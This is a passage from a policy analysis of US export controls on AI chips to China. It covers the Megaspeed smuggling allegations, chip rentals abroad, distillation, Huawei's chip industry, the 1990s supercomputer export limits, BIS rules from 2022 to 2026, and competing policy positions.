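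Senators had called Huang mainly because of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that, according to C4ADS, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. At $40,000 per chip, including a share of the server's cost, that would be about 115,000 chips, enough for the frontier training run that takes 100,000 H100s five months.

CFR's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) traces the growth of Megaspeed, relying partly on reporting by The New York Times. In October 2023 the Commerce Department blocked chip sales to companies headquartered in China, including their offices abroad. Three weeks later, Megaspeed passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, one of its executives, to a new company in Singapore. Four days after the transfer, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider, although it had no customers. Megaspeed ended the year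 with $5.7 million in cash. It then signed up Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent the money on chips, which suppliers could ship without a licence because Megaspeed was formally Singaporean.

This history strongly suggests that Megaspeed was set up to serve Chinese customers, but it does not show where the chips are. If they stayed in South-East Asia and Alibaba rented them, Alibaba got the computing power without anyone smuggling a chip into China. Suppliers could still have broken the rules if Megaspeed was really a Chinese company, and the violation would be clearer if they knew that it was.

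The Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation. The Commerce Department has blacklisted seven South-East Asian companies, including three with Megaspeed in their names. Megaspeed denies the allegations. Jensen Huang, who resigned in November after acknowledging a relationship with Alice Huang, returned later that month. Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, compared two of his written statements, the second of which is more cautious. On December 1 he told House investigators that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. In his statement for the Senate two days later, he wrote only that he "did not believe" it was doing so. Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, said that between the two statements Jensen Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, though the interview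 was held in private.

Chris McGuire, who wrote CFR's analysis and favours tight controls, thinks the most important question for national security is how many chips Megaspeed received and where they went. Huang did not answer it. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept receiving chips from Nvidia's other customers. Nobody has publicly traced any of the chips to the PLA.

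### Rented chips

Chinese companies have also used American chips without moving them to China. A gap in the export controls made most of this legal until BIS restricted large rentals in November 2026. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick et al., 2026) calls the new restriction long overdue.

In one of the well-documented deals, ByteDance, which owns TikTok, gained access to more than 2,000 Nvidia B200s in Norway through a Singapore subsidiary (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). The subsidiary supplied 73 per cent of the data-centre company's revenue in 2025. Two thousand B200s provide about as much compute as 4,500 H100s, so ByteDance would need nearly nine years to train a model like Grok 4 on them. A deal of this size is useful for running models and testing ideas, but a company that wants to train frontier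 models needs many such deals or much larger ones.

The PLA would probably not send secret data to a foreign data centre that uses American chips. Chips rented abroad are therefore likely to help it only through civilian models, which it can copy to its own computers once a company has trained them. If the November restriction works, it should reduce this indirect help without affecting the chips that the PLA rents inside China.

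### Distillation and downloaded models

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, lets a developer benefit from American compute without using American chips. If a leading American model's answers cost $20 per million tokens, a billion tokens cost $20,000. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on them takes sixteen H100s about 18 hours, as in the first example. In practice, developers collect more answers and select them carefully, but this still costs very little compared with training a frontier model. Distillation works best when the model being trained is already strong, and it mainly transfers abilities that the questions bring out. A developer still needs plenty of compute to build that strong model and to develop abilities the American model lacks.

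Laboratories everywhere use distillation, on their own models as well as others'. The dispute is about whether Chinese companies broke the rules to get other models' answers and how much they gained. The House committee writes that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using networks of proxies and fraudulent accounts to collect those answers. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model to make Kimi K3, Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, suggested that Moonshot had also evaded the chip controls, and BIS was investigating, according to TechCentral.ie.

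More than 20 technology companies, including Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft, rejected the charge that Kimi was built on stolen material. Their joint letter, quoted in CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, asked officials not to confuse distillation with unlawful copying. They mainly wanted to prevent a ban on open-weight models, and several of them make money when customers run such models. In China, Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also defends distillation as a widely accepted technique. Neither reply addresses fraudulent accounts, which would break a company's terms however the buyer used the answers. But the accusers have not shown publicly how good Kimi K3 would have been without Anthropic's model. If distillation contributed a lot, Moonshot's apparent efficiency came partly from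 Anthropic's compute.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the PLA can use it with few chips. The House committee says that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing. At $3 per chip-hour, $3,000 is enough to rent sixteen H100s for about two and a half days.

The indirect effect of chip controls therefore depends on what other countries publish. If Chinese laboratories fell far behind, the PLA could switch to the best open-weight model from anywhere else. For now, switching might set the PLA back, since the committee found that the United States has no open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones on price and performance. The committee wants American companies to build one, but if they publish its weights, the PLA could use it in place of any Chinese model that the controls prevented.

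### Does denial speed up China's own chip industry?

Huang has long argued that the controls give Huawei a protected home market. He made that argument again to the House investigators and warned against repeating what he called America's mistake in 5G, the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier. He left both points out of his Senate statement two days later.

By September 2026 Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems that join many AI chips into one machine, to over 370 customers, and AsiaOne reports that American export controls helped it become a prominent supplier. Huawei says that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), but the claim rests on Huawei's own data, and outselling Nvidia is easier when the American and Chinese governments both restrict Nvidia's sales. Leading laboratories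 have also started to train models on Chinese chips, which is a better sign of progress. Yicai Global's *ByteDance Trains AI Models on Chinese Chips* (2026) reports that ByteDance has used them for the first and largest stage of training its Seed-OSS models.

Those who favour controls reply that China would be building its own chip industry anyway. Feith points out that it came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls. That shows Beijing does not need an embargo to prompt it to build an industry, although an embargo could still make it build one faster. Bresnick adds that pausing the controls would not change Beijing's plans, because Chinese leaders know Washington could cut them off again at any time.

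Beijing's behaviour supports this view. It has told data-centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and chip factories to buy half of their tools from Chinese makers. According to Bresnick, officials have reportedly also told laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference, while considering H200s for advanced research. In *Chinese AI giants bypass US chip curbs with Southeast Asian compute hubs*, Lee describes an order to stop using foreign hardware to develop models, which pushed more training overseas. Since Beijing already limits foreign chips when it could have more of them, it will not let its companies become dependent on Nvidia if Washington relaxes a rule.

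Denying China H200s would probably have little short-term effect on Huawei's output, because Huawei already cannot meet demand and extra customers would not immediately enable it to make more chips. IFP therefore expects H200 sales to add to China's compute and do little to slow its drive for self-sufficiency.

Huang's argument is stronger over several years. Customers who cannot buy Nvidia chips pay for Huawei's next factory, report faults in its chips and write software for them. Huawei needs this help because it counts only 5,270 monthly active developers for its AI chips, while Nvidia counts millions. Each large company that rewrites its code for Huawei's Ascend chips makes switching easier for the next, and companies that switch may not return to Nvidia if Washington lifts the controls.

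Controls on chipmaking machines, by contrast, limit how many good chips Huawei can make, however many customers it has. Since 2019 the United States and the Netherlands have kept China from buying ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so Chinese manufacturers have had to print the finest features in several passes on older machines. CSIS notes that SMIC used this method in 2022 to reach a more advanced generation of chips than experts had thought possible, but the process is inefficient. Huawei is reportedly testing its own extreme ultraviolet machine. If it works in volume production, the controls will lose their most effective limit on China's chip supply. Until then, denying chips probably speeds up China's progress in software and design more than its production.

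### Who gets the scarce chips?

The PLA might get all the chips it wanted even in a severe national shortage. IAPS estimates that 100,000 H200s could serve more than 800 million users a month. At that rate, 250 H200s would serve all of the PLA's roughly 2 million active personnel. If each of them used a hundred times as much computing as an ordinary user, to run AI agents or process intelligence, the PLA would need 25,000, which is 6 to 16 per cent of IFP's estimate for Huawei's output in 2026.

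The Chinese government can give the military priority access to computing power. According to CSIS, a Communist Party commission created in 2023 under a vice premier oversees science and technology policy, and a national network begun in 2022 is meant to pool computing power from across the country. In an emergency, officials could take over civilian data centres. Even 1 per cent of China's existing compute would give the military about 27,000 H100-equivalents.

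There is little sign that PLA units can simply take the chips they want in peacetime. They advertise for chips, sign commercial rental contracts and sometimes fail to get what they ordered. CSIS expects Beijing to concentrate chips so that at least one Chinese laboratory can keep up with the American ones, which could leave fewer for PLA units. Priority access to Huawei's chips would do little for a unit whose code depends on Nvidia's CUDA software.

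Bresnick, who supports stricter controls, thinks a chip shortage could limit the PLA's plans to use AI broadly but would not affect many of its computer-vision systems. He calls the controls a way to buy time. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes the related argument that America's advantage in total compute would matter even if Chinese models caught up, because a country with more chips can use its models more widely. This is persuasive for a whole economy but less so for a military that can take a few per cent of the national supply, because the shortage would then fall mostly on Chinese companies. The PLA would be affected later, when it lacked the models those companies had been unable to train.

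## How have governments turned forecasts of military use into export limits?

Officials who want to keep powerful computers from a foreign military have to set a performance limit for exports. The United States restricted computer sales to the Soviet Union and China during the Cold War, and in the 1990s it commissioned researchers to work out a limit based on how armed forces used computers. Officials have explained the limits in the AI chip rules since 2022 much less fully.

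### The supercomputer limits of the 1990s

Officials then measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. In September 1993 the Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. (By a rough conversion, one H200 reaches about 67 million MTOPS in 64-bit arithmetic.) The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already warned, in an appendix, that progress in ordinary computers was making fixed thresholds obsolete.

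The government asked a team at Stanford University for a better way to set the export limit. In *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) tested the three premises the controls depended on: that some important military problems needed powerful computers, that a country of concern had the scientists and armed forces to work on those problems, and that governments could control the computers. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) tested the same premises again in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*.

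The method had three steps:

1. Find the most powerful computers that governments can no longer control, for example because they are small, cheap and sold through many dealers. Their performance is the lower bound, since a limit below it would fail.
2. List the military applications of powerful computers and find out how much computing each one uses.
3. Look for important applications above the lower bound, and set the limit between the bound and what those applications need. If there are none, the controls have no purpose.

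In 1995 the team put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS and expected it to reach 7,000 by 1997. Many of the applications in American security programmes used about 7,000 MTOPS, or 10,000 and above, according to a summary by Congress's auditors, GAO (1998). A limit of 7,000 would therefore be enforceable and still catch the most demanding work, but it would not last long. Taking 4,500 as the starting point, the team's forecast implies that the lower bound would grow by about 25 per cent a year. At that rate, the time it would take to rise from 7,000 to 10,000 is:

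log(10,000 ÷ 7,000) ÷ log(1.25) ≈ 1.6 years

President Clinton announced new export limits in October 1995 that drew heavily on *Building on the Basics*. The rules sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies needed no licence, and countries the United States accused of supporting terrorism could buy almost nothing. China was in the third tier, where civilian buyers needed a licence for computers above 7,000 MTOPS and military buyers for those above 2,000.

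GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, found that the Stanford team had little empirical evidence that computers below the limit were uncontrollable, and had not assessed what countries of concern could do with faster machines. Goodman and his co-authors had measured what American programmes used, which may be quite different from what a Chinese or Indian programme would need.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticized the government for not working out how particular countries would use powerful computers, or at what level of performance, for any purpose except nuclear weapons. Officials had also named codebreaking, conventional weapons and military operations as uses. The Department of Energy finished its study of nuclear weapons only in June 1998, more than two years after the new limits took effect.

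Enforcement was weak too. A buyer could order a machine just under the limit and add processors later. By the end of 1998, American officials had carried out only one check in China on how a buyer was using a high-performance computer.

Ordinary computers soon exceeded the limits. Congress had required exporters to notify the government before selling machines above 2,000 MTOPS to countries in China's tier, and by 1999 some desktops were above that threshold. Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 that year as the first personal computer that the US government had classified as a weapon. The civilian limit for China's tier rose to 12,300 MTOPS in 1999, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later. The last of these limits was 19 times the 10,000 MTOPS at which the Stanford team had found many of the most demanding military uses.

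The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counted a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. A buyer could therefore get around even a well-chosen limit on single machines by assembling a controlled amount of computing power from machines that needed no licence. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a different measure of performance.

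The method eventually fails for any task that needs a fixed amount of computing. The lower bound keeps rising until it exceeds what the task needs, and then no limit can be both enforceable and useful. This has already happened for most of the nuclear calculations of the 1990s. Training a frontier model is different because the compute it needs has grown faster than the power of a single chip. The gap between what anyone can buy and what a frontier developer needs can therefore last for years, although the gap for last year's model closes quickly.

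### The first AI chip limits

BIS's October 2022 rule restricted a chip if its speed multiplied by its bit length reached 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of about 5,000 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS listed military uses in the rule's preamble, but it did not estimate how much computing each use needed or derive the 4,800 threshold from those uses.

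The rule included link speed because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. Nvidia responded with the A800, which computed as fast as the A100 but had links of 400 gigabytes per second. The A800 was legal to export, and its lower link speed slowed training only somewhat.

In October 2023, BIS dropped the link-speed test and kept the 4,800 limit, now expressed as total processing performance (TPP). It added the lower limits for data-centre chips with high performance for their area so that buyers could not get round the main limit by combining many small, powerful chips. Its stated reason had shifted towards the training of advanced models, for which buyers could evidently still use the A800 and H800. BIS also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries from which chips might reach China.

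At the same time, it restricted two Chinese chip designers and their subsidiaries, 13 organisations in all, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Factories abroad now needed a licence to make chips for these organisations with American technology. This reinforced the chip limit, since a Chinese designer could otherwise have ordered a rival to the A100 from a factory in Taiwan.

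Nvidia adapted again with the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 was just below the 2,400 at which a lighter licence requirement began for chips of its kind. The limit was designed to restrict training, and TPP does not count memory speed. Memory speed often determines how fast a chip can produce text, because the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to write each token. The H20's memory supplies 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H100's 3,350, so the H20 can write text for a single user about 20 per cent faster, with only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP.

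### The diffusion rule

BIS expanded the controls in October 2023 and in April, October and December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). The December 2024 expansion added high-bandwidth memory, a type of memory used in AI chips.

In the final week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended licensing worldwide. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. Most other countries could each receive about 790 million TPP (50,000 H100s) by the end of 2027, with more for companies that met security conditions. China and other countries under an American arms embargo remained barred.

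BIS also controlled models for the first time. A company needed a licence to export the parameters of a closed model if training it had taken at least 10²⁶ FLOP, about 16 times the compute used to train the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. Open-weight models were exempt, since anyone could already download them.

BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving trusted buyers access to the best models and large clusters, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. To do this, it had to estimate how much compute was harmless. An exception for amounts that did not pose a significant security risk let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

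Companies never had to comply with most of the rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that on May 13, 2025, two days before the main deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. BIS promised a replacement but gave no date. Morrison Foerster attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and American allies.

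The announcement left exporters unsure for a year whether companies headquartered in China still needed a licence wherever in the world they took delivery. That requirement dated from November 2023, but the diffusion rule had moved it into a new section of the regulations, so exporters asked whether it had lapsed with the rest of the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that the requirement still applied in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31. It also told legitimate data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they already had until further notice.

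### The H20 and the H200

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China because buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. Nvidia warned investors that the requirement could cost it $5.5 billion. In July the government reversed itself and said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15 per cent of the revenue from those sales. The chip had not changed, and the government published no new assessment of its military value.

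The H200 followed a similar course. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to the law firm Pillsbury. BIS published the rule five weeks later. By then it had added a test of memory speed, and the rule covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory slower than 6,500 gigabytes per second.

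The new limit, like that of 2022, is very close to an existing product.

| Rule | Limit | Nearest product |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | 4,800, with links of at least 600 GB/s | A100: about 5,000, with links of 600 GB/s |
| October 2023 | 2,400 for the lighter requirement | H20: about 2,370 |
| January 2026 | 21,000, with memory below 6,500 GB/s | MI325X: about 20,900, with memory of 6,000 GB/s |

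Nvidia designed the H20 to fit an existing limit. In the other two cases the chips came before the limits, and BIS names the H200 and MI325X as examples of what the 2026 rule allows. Regulators can reasonably set limits around particular chips, since a limit has to sort real products. But a limit set just above or just below a particular chip is weak evidence of how much computing a weapon or a headquarters needs.

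The cap on sales to China, set at half of sales to American customers, has even less to do with military need. If American customers buy twice as many H200s, Chinese customers may buy twice as many too, whatever the PLA might do with them. The cap does limit how far China could catch up using that chip, a goal BIS mentioned when it wrote that the conditions should keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding American ones.

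Sellers must also show that exports will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips meant for American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment.

### Letters about models

In 2026 officials also used licence letters for Anthropic's AI models. Such a letter requires one company to get a licence for a particular product or customer, and it takes effect immediately. BIS had used letters to stop sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China in August 2022, six weeks before it published the first chip rule.

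A letter can name a model, so officials do not need a figure like the diffusion rule's 10²⁶ FLOP. This is useful for limiting models that could be used for hacking, because training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But the government does not have to publish a letter or ask for comments on it, so outsiders may be unable to compare the limit with the reasons for it, as they can with a public rule.

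### The remote-access limit of November 2026

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its export controls to cover the renting of chips abroad. Its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence from anyone who supplies AI chips to a data centre knowing that the data centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies access to a significant volume of compute. Officials review applications case by case. The rule took effect on November 19, and data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to get a licence.

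A "significant" volume means more than 12 million TPP in total. For the H200 this is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 of them reach the limit. The table compares the limit with the orders and deals described earlier. It assumes that each of the cyber unit's servers held eight A100s.

| Chips | Total TPP | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Eight H200s rented by a Chinese university | 130,000 | 1% |
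| A PLA cyber unit's four servers for cracking passwords | 160,000 | 1% |
| Sixteen H100s sought by a PLA laboratory | 250,000 | 2% |
| 200 H200s, about what the PLA's logistics force could rent for a year | 3.2 million | 26% |
| ByteDance's 2,000 B200s in Norway | 72 million | 600% |
| 100,000 H100s, for training a frontier model in five months | 1.6 billion | 13,000% |

Most known PLA requests are for a few per cent of the limit or less. The largest order on record, a 474-node cluster for the National University of Defense Technology, would exceed the limit if about 95 of its nodes held eight H100s each. Separate rules already restrict much smaller sales to military users.

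The limit makes sense if it targets the companies that train Chinese models. A developer with 760 H200s running at 40 per cent of peak speed would need about eight months to train the 70-billion-parameter model, and more than 50 years to train one on the scale of Grok 4. BIS wrote that it wanted to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, so the rule would affect the PLA mainly by reducing the quality of the models it adopts.

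BIS also wants to stop people from using rented chips to run advanced models for military and intelligence purposes, but the limit is loose for that goal. At the earlier estimate of fewer than four H200s per attempt, 760 H200s could run about 210 AI hacking attempts at once. They could also give each of the 100,000 users of a system like Maven a million tokens per day.

The diffusion rule's exception for small buyers was 26.9 million TPP a year, more than twice the new limit. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the exception counted a year's deliveries to buyers outside China, while the new limit covers what Chinese customers can use at one time. BIS has not published a calculation showing why either number should not be half or double.

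Chinese companies might try to divide their rentals. BIS counts data centres together if operators have connected them to share work and data as a single system, so an operator cannot simply spread a customer's chips over several buildings. A company could perhaps rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected operators. Those chips would be useful for running models and for small experiments, but joining the ten sites for one large training run might lead BIS to count them together.

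The exemption for recommendation systems could be a bigger weakness. Online shops and social media companies use AI chips to choose what each user sees, and BIS considers this harmless. But the same chips can train a language model when traffic is low. The data centre operator therefore has to know what its customer is doing with them, and the difficulty of knowing this led Washington to control exports to whole countries.

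BIS also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS formally removed the diffusion rule in the same document that set these requirements, 18 months after announcing that it would.

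### New military assessments or trade bargaining?

The reasons BIS gives in its preambles have changed considerably since 2022, when it listed military uses and gave Chinese examples. In January 2026 it wrote about American technological superiority, the supply of chips to American customers and factory capacity, but named no weapon or military task. It addressed the PLA only indirectly, through the conditions on who may buy or use the chips.

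In November 2026 BIS again addressed military uses, this time of the models that rented chips can train and run. It listed weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, cyber-disruption, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. The emphasis on hacking fits the capabilities observed in AI models that year, so new evidence may have influenced the list. That evidence does not explain the timing, since Chinese companies had been renting American chips abroad for years.

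The H20 and H200 decisions look much more like bargaining. After the July 2025 reversal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the H20 had been part of a trade deal over magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a negotiating chip. China makes most of the world's rare-earth magnets, which American factories need for cars, aircraft and missiles. An official could therefore believe the H20 would be useful to China's military and still trade it for something the American armed forces needed more. If the government weighed those military benefits against each other, it has not published the comparison.

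The fee on the H200 also shaped the rule. BIS gives the easier review only to chips exported from the United States, while the same chip sent to China directly from a factory in Taiwan still faces a presumption of denial. Passing through the United States doesn't change what a chip can do for the PLA, but it lets an American laboratory test the chip and the government collect a tariff on it. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that a tariff increase with the same performance thresholds accompanied the rule.

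Defenders of the sales, including Huang, also argue that denying chips helps Huawei. This is a forecast about industry rather than a new finding about military use, and it could be right even if the H200 were very useful to the PLA. The rules contain no comparable estimates of the A100's military value in 2022 and the H200's in 2026.

A rule on subsidiaries is perhaps the clearest case of trade taking priority. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions on listed organisations to companies at least half owned by them. The rule was aimed at buyers with military ties, who could otherwise place orders through unlisted subsidiaries. BIS suspended it for a year that November, as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged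 the suspension to January 10, 2027, without giving a reason.

BIS issued the November rule a week after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. However, officials had been preparing such a rule for some time. The Information reported in *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* that it could help the department answer its critics. The scandal probably influenced the rule's timing more than its content.

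BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. The Treasury has led the trade talks with China, so its role might suggest that the rule was a bargaining tool, but the National Security Council would naturally write a rule with a military purpose. The rule did not help the talks at first. The next day China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

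The two 2026 rules are hard to reconcile with any single forecast of military use. In January the government made up to about 890,000 H200s eligible for export to China, by IAPS's estimate. In November it required a licence before a foreign data centre could give Chinese customers access to more than 760. Officials can refuse licences under either rule, so the rules don't contradict each other legally. But if 760 H200s in Malaysia are a significant volume of compute, a thousand times as many in China must be too, and the PLA could get access to those much more easily.

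### Bills in Congress

Congress has been trying to take some of these decisions away from the administration. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded lawmakers to drop a chip measure called the GAIN AI Act from the annual defence bill. But by December 9, 2026, the House's final version of the next defence bill included three export control bills, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

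- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act, as its sponsors first introduced it in 2025, would require exporters to build in a way to verify a chip's location and to report signs of diversion.
- The MATCH Act concerns the machines that make chips, including those from ASML.

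The lawmakers had been working on these bills for months. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding them to the defence bill just before Jensen Huang's hearing in early December, and anger at Huang helped win support. Lawmakers were again reacting more to possible smuggling than to a new assessment of the PLA.

Putting chip export limits in the defence bill helps them pass because lawmakers rarely vote it down. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, also covers fighter aircraft, submarines, intelligence agencies, water projects and forests. A member who dislikes one chip provision has to weigh it against everything else in the bill.

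Blackwell chips already face a presumption of denial, so the AI Overwatch Act would change little at first. It would mainly prevent the president from reversing that policy by rule, as he did for the H200, whose TPP is less than half that of a B200. In 1997 Congress used the same annual bill to fix the notification level at 2,000 MTOPS, which Apple's desktop passed within two years. To raise the level, the president had to report to Congress and wait six months.

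## How far should export controls follow forecasts of military capability?

If a government waits for proof that a technology has given an enemy a new weapon, the chips have usually shipped by the time the proof arrives. Acting on a forecast avoids this delay, but denying the chips has immediate drawbacks and the benefit may never come. Almost nobody in the American debate wants to sell chips to the PLA, but people disagree about how much else to restrict because of what the PLA might do later. The table applies five common positions to the same three transactions.

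| Position | 10,000 H200s sold to Alibaba | 10,000 H200s that Alibaba rents in Malaysia | A small Jetson board sold to a Chinese drone maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict only military users and uses | Allow, if Alibaba keeps the PLA off them | Allow on the same terms | Refuse only if the drones are for the PLA |
| Deny frontier-scale compute to China | Refuse | Refuse, if the rule covers renting | Refuse only if the drones are for the PLA |
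| Sell chips a generation behind | Allow | Allow | Refuse only if the drones are for the PLA |
| Control demonstrated capability | Depends on what tests show such chips can do | Depends on the same tests | Could refuse any buyer, if tests show the board guides weapons well |
| Control rented compute and models | Left to the rules on sales | Refuse | Refuse only if the drones are for the PLA |

### Restrict only military users and uses

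American policy before 2022 was close to this position. In *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, Paul Triolo argues for moving back towards it while keeping some limits on the newest chips. He works for a consultancy that advises companies on China, and some of its clients may gain from looser rules. He says that all armed forces borrow civilian technology, so military-civil fusion does not make every Chinese company a military supplier. A narrow rule also stops fewer harmless sales and is harder for Beijing to portray as an attempt to slow China's economy.

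Triolo thinks Beijing is trying to apply a narrow rule like this to its own exports. In late 2025 a senior Chinese trade official objected to the idea that China's rare earths might come back to it inside American missiles.

Military use of exported chips is hard to detect. Tang and Tran (2026) write in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that buyers in China can redirect chips after import and hide behind shell companies. Nvidia has software that can report which country some of its newer chips are in, but early versions of this technology are accurate only to within a few hundred miles. That might reveal a chip in a country where it isn't allowed, but not whether a PLA unit is using a legally located chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that export controls rest on the assumption that somebody can verify a chip's use after the sale, but provide no way to do so.

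Better checks would help. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) concedes that most of its proposals rely partly on documents that an exporter or owner could fake, but argues that several weak checks are more effective together. If three independent checks each caught 30 per cent of diverted shipments, together they would catch about 66 per cent.

Even perfect checks on chips would not stop the PLA from using a civilian company's models, because it can run them without access to that company's chips. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s also wanted Qwen-32B, which Alibaba had already published. American officials also disagree about which companies count as military. Triolo says that the Pentagon linked Alibaba, Baidu, BYD and Tencent to the Chinese military, then took down an updated list in February 2026 under pressure from the White House.

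### Deny frontier-scale compute to China

Bresnick, Buchanan and Feith favour denying the most advanced chips to every buyer in China, as does Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. According to Triolo, Amodei supports the controls partly because he thinks democracies must win the contest over AI. Anthropic also competes with the Chinese laboratories that the controls restrict.

Bresnick makes the most careful case. He presents denial only as a way to gain time. He says the Pentagon should use that time to train American forces to hide from AI-assisted surveillance and to operate when an enemy floods them with false data, and to adopt useful AI. A country-wide rule has the advantage that officials do not have to predict which Chinese laboratory will train the model that the PLA eventually adopts.

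Triolo replies that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis before the October 2022 controls, and that supporters still cannot say what the controls have slowed or what the United States has gained. He also wrote in early 2026 that there was no evidence of any military getting a decisive new capability from generative AI. The hacking results later that year weaken this objection, though no one has shown that hacking of this kind would decide a war.

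The success of export controls is hard to measure because, as Tang and Tran point out, Washington has never settled whether it wants to cap China's capability, slow its progress or merely influence how it develops. Any strong Chinese model counts as a failure if the aim is a cap, but one that arrives nine months late may count as a success if the aim is delay.

By the end of 2026, the politics favoured denial. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia scrutiny shifts US debate toward tighter chip controls* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, said scrutiny of Nvidia had made both the White House and Congress more likely to tighten limits. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accused Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes for China. The scandal is a good reason to enforce the rules better, but it provides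 little evidence about how strict they should be.

### Sell chips a generation behind

Jensen Huang and David Sacks, who was advising the White House on AI, persuaded President Trump to allow H200 sales to China in December 2025. They argued that the sales would pay for American research and keep Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Huang says nearly half of the world's AI developers are in China. If those developers keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, Huawei will find it harder to win customers anywhere.

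Triolo wants to make this a general rule, with a sliding scale that officials would update regularly on the advice of a technical panel. He suggests counting only Nvidia's Rubin chips, or even only the Feynman generation due in 2028, as cutting edge. That would allow exports of the Blackwell chips that the AI Overwatch Act would block. He would also treat only the newest manufacturing processes as advanced, which would loosen the limits on chipmaking machines. That is a much bigger concession, because those limits restrict China's own chip supply more than any others do.

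A generation's lag is a smaller handicap than it sounds. Triolo puts the H200 more than 18 months behind the frontier. If the speed of the best chips doubles every 1.4 years, as Del Sozzo and colleagues found for 16-bit arithmetic, the disadvantage after 18 months is:

2^(1.5 ÷ 1.4) ≈ 2.1

A Chinese company could make up for using older chips by buying about twice as many and paying for the extra electricity. A rule based on chip age therefore also needs a limit on quantity, or it will mainly raise costs.

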